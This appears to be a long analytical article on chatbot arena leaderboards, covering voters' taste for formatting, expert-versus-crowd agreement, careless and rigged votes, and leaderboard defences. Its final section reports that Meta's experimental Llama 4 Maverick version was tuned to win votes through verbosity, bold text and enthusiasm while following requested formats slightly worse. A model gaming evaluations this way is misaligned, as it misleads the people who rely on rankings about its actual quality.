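An arena's overall style coefficient is roughly an average of the coefficients for its tasks. If task $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the battles and has coefficient $\gamma_k$, then

$$\gamma_{\text{overall}} \approx \sum_k w_k \gamma_k$$

The average has to use log-odds rather than percentages. On Compar:IA, the +38.9% for bold text in advice multiplies the odds by 1.389, and the natural logarithm of 1.389 is 0.329. The −11.8% for translation multiplies them by 0.882, whose logarithm is −0.126. An imaginary arena with equal numbers of advice and translation requests would have an overall coefficient of

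$$0.5 \times 0.329 + 0.5 \times (-0.126) \approx 0.102$$

Since $e^{0.102}$ is about 1.11, bold text in this arena would go with 11% higher odds of winning. If nine-tenths of the requests were for advice, the coefficient would be 0.283 and the odds would be 33% higher, even if voters' tastes were exactly the same.

The real average also depends on how much the two answers differ within each task, because battles with larger differences in bold text influence the regression more. Suppose the differences are typically twice as large for advice as for translation, and the two coefficients use the same unit. Advice then gets about four times the weight of translation, because the weight depends on the square of the difference. With equal numbers of requests, the overall figure would be about 27% rather than 11%.

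Weighting Compar:IA's nine tasks by their number of battles gives an average of about +23% for bold text, somewhat above the +19.0% for all battles, which include prompts labelled "other". Code makes up about 12% of the battles in those nine tasks. Increasing that to 25.78%, the share of coding prompts on Arena, and shrinking the other tasks in proportion would raise the figure for bold only to about +24%.

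The same change would raise the overall figure for code blocks more, from about +1.4% to +3.2%. These estimates are only a rough guide to how Arena's voters would behave, because the two sites define coding differently and the estimates come from French conversations.

On Compar:IA, bold text is positively associated with winning votes in every large task, so the mix of prompts mainly affects the size of the association. Translation would have to rise from about 3% of labelled battles to more than 60% before the average association reached zero.

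## How often would a careful judge agree with the crowd?

If voters often pick a tidy answer over a correct one, someone who checks the facts should often disagree with them. Several teams have tested arena votes by having careful readers judge the same battles again. Their agreement with the crowd ranged from 48% to 83%, but these figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often two judges would agree by chance.

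### The 2024 check on Chatbot Arena

For its 2024 paper on the site, LMSYS sampled 160 battles pairing GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, with two much weaker ones, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two Berkeley graduate students, whom LMSYS calls experts, judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle. The original voters agreed with them 72.8% to 83.1% of the time, and LMSYS concluded that the crowd's votes were of decent quality.

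Unequal models make this kind of agreement easy. GPT-4-Turbo usually gave the better answer, so everyone picked it most of the time. If a voter picks it with probability $p$ and an expert with probability $q$, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, then

$$P(\text{agree}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

In battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama, the crowd chose GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and one expert chose it 89.4% of the time. If they had voted independently at those rates, they would have agreed on 74.6% of battles by chance, but they actually agreed on 72.8%.

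The table compares each agreement rate with the rate expected by chance. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement equals the rate expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Judges compared | Agreement | By chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
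| | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

The chance figures assume that nobody called a tie. LMSYS doesn't explain how it counted ties, so the kappas are rough. The agreement rates also have margins of error of at least about six points because the sample is small.

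*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI assistants use people's stored preferences, gives an extreme example of the same problem. Two people agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments, but they had put nearly everything in the same category, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement.

Someone who always chose GPT-4-Turbo, without reading the answers, would have agreed with the experts between 82.5% and 89.4% of the time. The crowd agreed with the experts less often than that in all four comparisons.

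The votes still carried information. Random voting would have picked GPT-4-Turbo half the time, but the crowd picked it 81% of the time against Llama and 76% against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Many voters must have noticed something that set its answers apart, though that could have been accuracy, presentation or both. The check is much weaker evidence that voters could tell when the weaker model gave the better answer.

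It is also weak evidence about the site's usual battles, because Arena deliberately concentrates on pairing models of similar strength. If two judges each pick the stronger model two thirds of the time, they agree by chance on only 56% of battles.

#### Why did the judges disagree?

LMSYS attributed most of the disagreement between the experts to prompts with no right answer. One example is a request for the critical elements of a "product mindset" for startup founders. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama listed much the same points, but GPT-4-Turbo used short titles with bullets underneath, while Llama used a numbered list of brief paragraphs. LMSYS thought either answer could be called better. A voter could reasonably choose between such answers on layout, and fact-checking would not show the vote to be wrong.

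LMSYS also describes a further gap of 5 to 10 points between the crowd and the experts, which it attributes mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The individual figures vary more than that. Against Llama, the crowd agreed with the experts 12 to 17 points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the crowd agreed with one expert more often than the other expert did.

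### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI reached a much harsher verdict in the post that made the two-second claim, disagreeing with 52% of 500 votes.

The post describes two of these votes. In one, the winning answer claimed that Dorothy says a line from *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly said that she speaks it on arriving in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

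These are clear mistakes, and simple arithmetic is enough to check the cake pan answer. Surge AI says the voter chose the wrong answer because it looked more confident, but gives no evidence for this. Two examples also can't show how many of the other disputed votes involved factual errors rather than differences of taste.

Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them or how it counted ties. The treatment of ties alone could change what the 52% means. If the sample contained only decisive votes and Surge AI's judges also had to pick a side, random votes would disagree with the judges half the time, so the crowd would have done no better than chance.

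If the judges could use all four of Arena's buttons, and used them in the same proportions as voters did in the 2023–24 vote log, they would agree with voters by chance only 27% of the time. Agreement of 48% would be well above that, with a kappa of about 0.29, which is within the crowd's range in LMSYS's check. A figure of 48% could therefore describe either useless votes or fairly ordinary ones.

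The agreement rate also depends on which votes are checked. A careful judge would disagree with the crowd more often on battles between evenly matched models, or on votes already marked as doubtful, than on a random sample.

Surge AI also doesn't report how often its own judges agreed with one another, and experts can disagree a great deal. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research ideas written by language models. On the 3,888 battles judged by at least two experts, they agreed about overall quality only 56.8% of the time, with ties counted as half votes. If Surge AI's judges agreed no more often than that, it would be hard to blame most of the 52% on careless voters.

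Despite so much disagreement, the ranking in *Ideation Arena* was stable. Rankings based on random halves of the experts had an average correlation of 0.980 with the full ranking. Combining many votes tends to cancel out individual differences in judgment, but not a preference that most voters share.

### Researchers judging scientific answers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, checked votes on an arena for questions about scientific literature. Most arenas take votes from anyone who turns up, but they began with 102 researchers, who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and were given an hour's training.

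Zhao and colleagues picked 400 of their battles, 100 from each of four broad disciplines, and had a second researcher with a similar background judge each battle. The second researcher agreed with the first on 82% of them, from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. They report a kappa of 0.76, using a version that gives partial credit for near-agreement. If the sample had the same mix of votes as the whole arena, chance agreement would have been about 40%, and ordinary kappa about 0.70.

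That is far higher than the crowd's agreement with the experts in LMSYS's check. It is also higher than the agreement between LMSYS's two experts, perhaps because the SciArena researchers had training and judged a narrower range of questions.

The researchers also judged some of their own battles again after at least two weeks, and reached the same verdict 94% of the time.

People don't always agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

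If people agree with their own earlier choices only 68% of the time, an audit can't expect a second judge with exactly the same tastes to agree with them more often. Some votes that an audit counts as wrong would have gone the other way if the same person had voted again later in the week.

#### How many votes were wrong?

After SciArena opened to the wider research community, Zhao and colleagues audited 150 of the new votes. Three team members each reviewed 50 and judged whether other people would accept the voter's choice. They set aside 17 votes because they didn't know the subject well enough.

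| Verdict on the vote | Votes | Share of 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly reasonable: most people would agree | 98 | 73.7% |
| Vague: acceptable, but so is another choice | 23 | 17.3% |
| Wrong: most reviewers would disagree | 12 | 9.0% |

The middle category is useful because a simple agreement rate would count many of its votes as errors. With only 133 votes, the true share of wrong votes could be between about 5% and 15%.

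The audit was probably lenient. Its reviewers judged votes that had already been cast, whereas LMSYS's experts chose for themselves, and it is easier to accept a vote as reasonable than to reach the same choice independently. The reviewers also had an interest in finding that their own site worked well, and only one person reviewed each vote.

There is some separate evidence that SciArena's voters paid attention to content. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model check whether the citations in each answer supported its claims. Answers with supporting citations were more likely to win, and those with irrelevant or contradictory ones were more likely to lose. Earlier research had found that users of Search Arena, a general site for models that search the web, rewarded supporting and irrelevant citations about equally.

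None of this measures the researchers' preference for formatting, because SciArena tells models to write plain text and has another model clean up any remaining markdown. Two voters therefore can't agree merely because they both like bold text, but they also never have to choose between a well-formatted answer and a better one.

### Are voters becoming less attentive?

Chen and colleagues followed Arena's voters from May 2023 to August 2024, using 1,260,967 blind votes on pairs of unchanged models. They reasoned that if voters became less attentive, and so worse at telling the two answers apart, the stronger model's share of decisive votes would move towards one half.

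Among pairs at least 20 rating points apart, the stronger model won 66.7% of decisive votes. Between January and August 2024, when voters cast 92% of the study's votes, the stronger model's share changed by 0.00 percentage points a month. The 95% interval for the change over the whole period runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.9. The share fell during 2023, at one stage to 9.4 points below its May level, but that drop is based on relatively few votes and a small set of early models.

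Voters did become harder to please. "Both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 points a month. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of these votes rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

A change in who was voting can't explain all of this, unless many of the "same" voters were different people sharing a network address. The rise within the same voter was 1.90 points a month, and 2.30 points when the same voter judged the same pair again more than a month later. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

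Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes rose only slightly, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Models were improving about as fast as expectations were rising.

Chen and colleagues suppose that a voter clicks "both are bad" when neither answer seems to meet a minimum standard. These votes could become more common because the standard rises, or because voters look more closely and find more faults. Neither would be expected of voters who are losing interest. But the votes can't separate the two explanations, so the rise in "both are bad" votes isn't proof of closer reading.

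A bored voter might also click "both are bad" to finish a battle. If careless voters did this more often, the remaining votes that pick a winner would come from people who are more careful, and a decline in attention across the site could go unnoticed.

The flat trend also doesn't show how attentive voters were at the start. If a fixed share of them had clicked at random throughout, the stronger model would have won less often, but its win rate would still have been flat.

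A steady preference for formatting would go unnoticed for a different reason. The log contains no answer text, and Chen and colleagues used the votes to decide which model was stronger. If voters consistently liked bold text, a model that used a lot of it would earn a higher rating and keep winning at a constant rate.

### Do experts like formatting too?

An expert may agree with a crowd vote only because they share the crowd's taste for formatting. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that experts do have this taste. Its arena is open only to clinicians, who ask medical questions and choose between two anonymous answers. It had collected 1,571 votes by November 2025.

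Wu and colleagues measured style differences much as Arena does. If their coefficients are natural logarithms, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 88% higher odds of winning, with an interval from 35% to 174%. Answers with more lists had 33% lower odds, and headers made no clear difference.

The opposite signs for bold text and lists may not be reliable, because there are so few votes to separate the effects of the two features. An answer one standard deviation ahead on bold text, lists and headers would win an otherwise even contest 58% of the time, similar to the figures from Compar:IA.

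Some clinicians gave formatting as the reason for their vote. One wrote, "Essentially a tie, but clearer formatting," which is a sensible way to choose between two equally good answers. Only 153 votes came with an explanation. In about a third of those, the clinician praised depth and detail, and in about a fifth, the clinician mentioned accuracy.

Most of these expert clinicians probably skimmed the answers too, unless they did much of their reading while the models were still writing. They spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair and an average of 2.5 minutes. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters and the others 3,804, or roughly 1,350 words together, which would take an adult reading 240 words a minute more than five minutes. Wu and colleagues contrast the clinicians' times with those of Arena's users, who they say typically spend only a few seconds, but they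 cite no measurement.

Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. In Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors, the kappa between the crowd and the experts was only 0.08. The kappa between two AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude, was 0.51, but both rated long answers with several minor factual errors above short correct ones.

Agreement rates are a poor way to detect a preference for formatting. Suppose two answers are equally good, and voters and experts each pick the better-formatted one 60% of the time. They would agree on 52% of battles. If the experts had no such preference, they would agree with voters on 50%, and it would take about 2,400 battles to tell the two rates apart.

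Counting how often the disputed votes went to the more formatted answer would be more useful. If voters overvalue formatting and careful judges don't, most of those votes should have gone to that answer. None of these audits reports this count, even though Surge AI accuses voters of this bias. The 52% of votes that Surge AI disputed come to 260, enough to distinguish a share of 57% from an even split.

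The count would still miss a preference for formatting that voters and judges share equally, because the disputed votes would then split evenly. An arena could avoid this by showing the judges the same answers as plain text. Even then, some of the votes the judges rejected could be justified if the layout made the answer easier to use.

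## What do careless and dishonest votes do to the formatting preference?

A voter who hasn't read the answers might pick one at random or pick the one with more headers. Random votes weaken the measured preference for formatting, while votes based on layout strengthen it. Careless voting can therefore explain the preference only if careless voters tend to choose by layout.

### Careless, dishonest and arbitrary votes

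Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, describe three kinds of vote that could make a leaderboard unreliable. Apathetic votes come from people who have little reason to judge well and click at random or without much thought. Adversarial votes come from people who want to move a particular model up or down, regardless of the answers. Arbitrary votes come from people who make a real effort, but whose choice between the answers is mainly a matter of taste.

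To test how much poor votes could distort a ranking, researchers took 55,000 public votes on 64 models from Chatbot Arena and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They then replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones and checked the ranks of three models. In a separate simulation, they changed the same percentages into votes for the model being checked. Those percentages apparently refer to the model's own battles, since the three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the data.

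| Model | Simulated votes | Original rank | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Random | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| | For the model | 21 | 23 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b | Random | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| | For the model | 39 | 36 | 32 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b | Random | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| | For the model | 36 | 34 | 34 | 29 |

Someone who controlled a tenth of a model's votes could raise it by 4 to 11 places. Random votes also moved two of the models by five places, but one rose and the other fell, as one would expect from chance. Random votes pull all win rates towards one half without favouring any model. This narrows the gaps between models, so the order of those that were already close depends on luck.

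Some of the smaller changes are probably noise too. Llama-2-7b fell two places when 1% of votes switched in its favour, and extra support shouldn't lower a model's rank.

The simulations show what would happen if a tenth of votes were random, but nobody knows the real share. Zhao and colleagues said they could not estimate it because no one had studied how the average visitor to such a site behaves.

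#### Why is a careless vote hard to spot?

Flagging a vote as careless because other people disagree with it assumes that careful people agree. Zhao and colleagues tested whether they do. They recruited four computer science undergraduates, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students judged answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, and gave separate ratings for qualities such as reasoning and writing style.

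The students hardly agreed with one another. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across the pairs of models and the qualities the students judged. Filtering out votes that disagreed with other people's would have discarded many conscientious votes.

Arenas usually have no second vote to compare anyway. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue page for the conversations that LMArena released in 2025, notes that the same prompt almost never goes to two different pairs of models.

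Arbitrary votes are a likely source of the formatting preference. Someone who reads two equally good answers and picks the one that is easier to scan has cast an arbitrary vote, but the choice is reasonable. Zhao and colleagues argue that arenas shouldn't treat such votes as noise, because it is useful to know that two models do about equally well on a question. If the preference comes mostly from these votes, removing careless voters wouldn't eliminate it.

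### Random clicks hide a preference

Suppose a share $r$ of votes is random and the remaining voters choose the more formatted answer with probability $p$. The more formatted answer then wins with probability

$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-r)\,p + \frac{r}{2}$$

The main Compar:IA estimate implies that one standard deviation more bold text gives an answer a 54.3% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. If one vote in five were random and the other voters had this preference, the observed figure would be

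$$0.8 \times 0.543 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 53.4\%$$

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives a simpler rule:

$$P_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-r)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a fifth of votes are random, every advantage over an even split shrinks by a fifth. Votes from people who always click the left-hand answer have the same effect, provided the more formatted answer is equally likely to appear on either side.

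The published 54.3% may already include random votes. If a fifth of the votes were random, removing them would raise the measured preference for the answer with more bold text to 55.4%.

Random votes also shrink the gaps between models, so they don't make formatting look much less important relative to quality. A model that would win 70% of its battles among attentive voters would win 66% if a fifth of the votes were random.

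### A few voters who follow the layout

Careless voters who choose by layout have the opposite effect. Suppose two answers are equally good and one has more formatting. One voter in ten always picks the more formatted answer, and the other nine split evenly. The more formatted answer wins

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 55\%$$

Now suppose that nobody follows such a rule, but every voter has a slight preference for formatting and picks the more formatted answer 55% of the time. That answer again gets 55% of the votes. If each person votes once, the two crowds produce the same pattern of votes, and even a million more votes wouldn't tell them apart.

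By the same calculation, the 54.3% figure for bold text would result if only about 9% of voters chose by bold text alone and everyone else ignored it. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all five formatting features has about a 59% chance of winning, which would take 18% of voters choosing by formatting alone. A mild preference among all voters would fit the results equally well, so these percentages don't estimate how many such voters exist.

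If a tenth of voters cause the whole formatting preference, an arena could in principle correct its ranking by finding those voters and removing their votes. This wouldn't work if every voter leans slightly towards formatted answers.

Pooled data offer only a limited clue to whether voters follow a fixed rule or an ordinary taste for formatting. Someone who always picks the more formatted answer should respond to one extra bold phrase as readily as to thirty, whereas the effect of an ordinary taste would probably grow with the difference. But people who judge by layout may not notice one extra phrase. If some respond only to large differences and others to small ones, the share of their combined votes going to the more formatted answer would also rise gradually as the difference grows.

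### What would repeated votes add?

Several votes from the same person would help tell the two crowds apart. The table shows how many people would choose the more formatted answer every time in a series of battles between equally good answers.

| Votes per person | One in ten always follows the layout | Everyone leans slightly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 30.3% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 5.0% |
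| 10 | 10.1% | 0.3% |

With two votes per person, the two crowds still look similar. With ten votes each, about one person in ten in the first crowd would have a perfect record, compared with one in 400 in the second.

In real battles, the answers also differ in content, so a researcher would have to estimate a separate style coefficient for each voter, or at least how much the coefficients vary between voters. Even then, a consistent preference for lists wouldn't prove carelessness, since someone might read every word and still find lists more useful. To detect carelessness, the researcher would also need reading times or answers with planted errors.

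The most suitable public data are the 33,000 conversations that Arena collected between April and June 2023, which include the full text, the vote, the time and an anonymised user identifier. They come from more than 13,000 users, or about two and a half conversations each, so most people voted too rarely to classify. A few regulars may have voted often enough. But the answers come from 20 models of that period and may not be formatted like those of current models.

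Votes by the same person are harder to link in newer data. The 140,000 conversations from LMArena (2025) come with markdown counts and a number for each session, but the listed key fields don't include a user identifier. LMArena assumes that all votes in a session generally come from one person. About 30% of votes, or roughly 40,000, follow an earlier vote in the same session, but they aren't independent tests of a voter's taste because each winning answer carries over into the next round.

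Neither of the other large datasets has both the voter identifiers and the answer text needed. The 2023–24 vote log has no answer text, and the Compar:IA release has no voter identifiers.

### How few votes can change first place?

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and IBM found that removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, or 0.003%, was enough to change the top-ranked model. Removing three was enough to change which models were in the top five.

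Two versions of GPT-4 held the first two places. The second-placed version had lost each of the two decisive votes to a model ranked below fortieth, and removing those votes moved it into first place. An AI judge rated both votes as untypical of what most users would prefer. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told The Decoder that nobody can know what the voters were thinking, "but maybe they mis-clicked or weren't paying attention" (*Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*).

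The fragility of first place isn't evidence of careless voting, though careless voting is possible. Huang, Shen and colleagues ran the same test on other data, including basketball results.

| Data | Removed to change first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.171% |
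| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.253% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.742% |

Removing 17 of almost 110,000 basketball games changes the top-ranked team, even though nobody votes on the results. When two competitors are nearly level, a few results decide their order. The test also selects the most influential votes for removal, and removing two votes at random would hardly ever have the same effect.

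MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, was much more robust. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully designed questions may be the reason. Another possible reason is that it compares only six models, which may be further apart in quality.

A few mistaken votes can change which model comes first, but they can't create a preference for formatting across the whole dataset. If the more formatted answer won 54.3% of 57,477 evenly matched contests, it would have about 4,900 more wins than the plainer one, and someone would have to delete that many of its wins to make the preference disappear.

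### Votes cast to move a model

Several teams have used past votes to simulate how many dishonest votes it would take to change a ranking. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) estimated roughly a thousand. They ran the simulation on an offline copy of Arena's leaderboard, and some of them work on Arena. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they usually had fewer votes.

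Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that adding hundreds of simulated votes to a record of about 1.7 million could be enough to raise a model's ranking. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, the manipulation also raised the target models by an average of four places on a leaderboard that controlled for length. Adjusting for an answer's style evidently doesn't protect a ranking from people who vote for a particular model.

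*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent estimates, using a dataset of about 100,000 votes. Dishonest votes equal to less than 2% of the total could raise many models by two or three places. With up to 10%, the largest rise was 20 places. Models just below a cluster of slightly higher-rated ones were the easiest to move.

Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of dishonest votes needed to change a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text leaderboard has millions of votes, compared with about 100,000 in their data, so changing it should take many more dishonest votes than they simulated, while Arena's smaller leaderboards are easier to change.

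All of these results come from simulations. In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard, but a successful attempt might go unnoticed.

#### Do dishonest votes reward formatting?

Someone who wants a model to rise on the leaderboard votes for it however its answers are formatted. These votes increase the raw number of wins for formatted answers if the model formats heavily, and reduce it if the model writes plain prose.

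The style regression includes a term for each model's strength, so it should mostly attribute dishonest votes for a favoured model to the model itself. The results of those battles don't depend on how much bold text the model happened to use, so these votes tend to weaken the estimated effect of bold text slightly, much as random votes do.

Dishonest votes would also have to be very numerous to explain the preference for formatting. Suppose that 1,000 of the 137,113 battles in the main Compar:IA analysis were decided by dishonest votes, all for the more formatted answer. If honest voters would have split evenly in those battles, the dishonest votes would raise the overall share of wins for formatted answers by less than 0.4 percentage points. The advantage for bold text is about 4.3 points. A thousand dishonest votes could therefore explain only a small part of the preference, though they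 might be enough to change a model's position on the leaderboard.

### Would a filter catch someone who skims?

Arenas have several defences against bad votes, most of them designed to stop manipulation. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which the company has since replaced, singled out attacks that overload the site with traffic and attacks in which one person poses as many users. By the time Huang, Nasr and colleagues published their study, the site had bot protection, rate limits and a way to detect malicious users. It was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from programs.

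The table shows what each defence is for and how it is likely to affect a sincere voter who only skims. It includes the reading-time checks that some smaller arenas use.

| Defence | What it is meant to stop | Effect on a sincere voter who skims |
|---|---|---|
| Bot check | Automated votes | None |
| Login | One person posing as many | None directly, but it links the person's votes |
| Rate limit | Very large numbers of votes | None, unless the person votes very often |
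| Abnormal-voter test | Votes unlike other people's | Probably none |
| Reading-time check | Votes cast too quickly | Rejects the fastest votes |

Bot checks also miss some automated votes. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got automated votes past the site's checks. They voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking.

The abnormal-voter test looks more promising, because it examines how people vote. In the version LMSYS described in 2024, the site compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. If someone repeatedly backs models that hardly anyone else preferred in those match-ups, the site flags them as abnormal.

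LMSYS tried the test on 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times, and on 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 13 of the abnormal users and one ordinary user. About 90% of the flagged users were therefore abnormal. LMSYS calls this the true positive rate, but that term normally means the share of abnormal users who were flagged, which was 52%. LMSYS found that the 12 abnormal users the test missed behaved abnormally only some of the time.

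A voter who skims and picks the tidier answer would probably pass, because the test uses the models' identities and not the appearance of their answers. Other voters also tend to prefer formatted answers, so the skimmer's votes would look fairly normal. A voter who checks facts and often finds that the less popular model was right would look more suspicious. When earlier voters have split evenly between two models, a vote for either one is unremarkable, whatever the voter's reason.

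Most people also vote too rarely to be tested individually. LMSYS had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users when it described the method, an average of fewer than three each.

Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of models with everyone else's, since people tend to agree more about models than about individual answers. This could expose a frequent voter who clicks at random. It would be less useful against someone who picks the more heavily formatted answer without reading, because popular models tend to format more and that person's ranking could still resemble everyone else's.

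Min and colleagues tried discarding individual votes in which a clear favourite lost. With the strictest filter, their most effective vote-rigging methods still raised the target model by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest. Such a filter would also discard honest votes for a weaker model that happened to give the better answer.

Arena's current rules don't seem to target skimming either. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed, but doesn't mention any check on whether voters read the answers. Arena's FAQ says visitors may vote as often as they like.

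Some defences against manipulation could increase careless voting. Fleisig and colleagues recommend preventing people from viewing many comparisons without voting, because dishonest voters may skip the ones that don't interest them. But many honest visitors also leave without voting. If the site required a vote before they could continue, some would probably click whichever answer looked better.

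Logins would be more useful for studying the problem, because they would let an arena follow one person's votes over time without mixing them up with votes from others who share a network address. Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous, so the remaining voters might have different tastes from earlier ones.

Asking voters for more than a click might address careless voting directly. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest letting people record how confident they are, so that an arena could give less weight to near-guesses. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking for a written reason, which could encourage people to think again or abstain. Either request would demand more effort from voters and might put some off voting. Asking for a written reason might also strengthen the preference for formatting in close battles, as it may have done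 in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment.

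## How does the voters' preference reach the models?

Voters' taste for formatting can change the models. A developer can test several versions of a model on a leaderboard and release the one that wins most often, or it can use votes as training data. Either way, the model's answers may become more heavily formatted without anyone at the company deciding that they should.

### Picking the version that wins

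Arena lets companies test unreleased models under aliases. Singh and colleagues sampled the site's battles from January to March 2025 and found 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including Arena's leaderboard for models that can read images brings Meta's total to 43.

Testing many versions raises the best score even if the company learns nothing from the tests. If the scores of $N$ versions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the best one will on average beat the mean by

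$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] - \text{mean} \approx c_N\, s, \qquad c_{10} \approx 1.5,\quad c_{20} \approx 1.9,\quad c_{50} \approx 2.2$$

The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on $s$, and the two sides disagree about it. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Those figures can't describe the same simulation, because adding versions never lowers the expected maximum. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects the gain to vanish as new votes arrive.

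Eleven points is roughly what luck in the voting would produce if all 50 versions were equally good. Arena is right that the effect of luck fades, but the effect of a real difference that voters like, possibly formatting, does not.

Suppose two versions of a model are equally good, but one is half a standard deviation ahead on all five Compar:IA formatting features in every battle. In the French study, being a full standard deviation ahead on all five was associated with 44% higher odds of winning. If that association were causal and held on Arena, the more formatted version would score about 32 points higher. Even if each score had a margin of error of 22 points either way, a developer choosing by score would pick the more formatted version about 98 times in 100, and more often with more votes.

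Singh and colleagues also tested Cohere's models privately on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference that Arena attributes to statistical noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. The second result is more relevant because developers normally choose between versions that differ, but the two versions' confidence intervals still overlap slightly.

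Arena says that it published its testing policy in March 2024, that any provider can submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that helping companies find their best models is good. After the criticism, it planned a new rule. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would mark its model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes would correct for luck, but companies could still select the version that best suited voters' tastes. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained that Arena's first response avoided this issue. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many versions a company had tested and how each had scored.

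### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces, cited an LMArena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that the version that took second place on the leaderboard was different from the one people could download. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

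LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used them to compare the two versions. They gave the released version the same prompts and had a Gemini model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. They summarised the judgments with a measure called strength:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait}$$

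Here $\kappa$ is Cohen's kappa, with chance agreement set at one half. A strength of 1 means the experimental version showed more of the trait in every pair, and −1 means the released version always did.

| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
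| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |

A strength of 0.96 means the experimental version used more bold and italics in at least 96% of the pairs. It also used a lot of emoji, according to The Decoder. Although it was tuned to please people, it was slightly worse at following the format they asked for.

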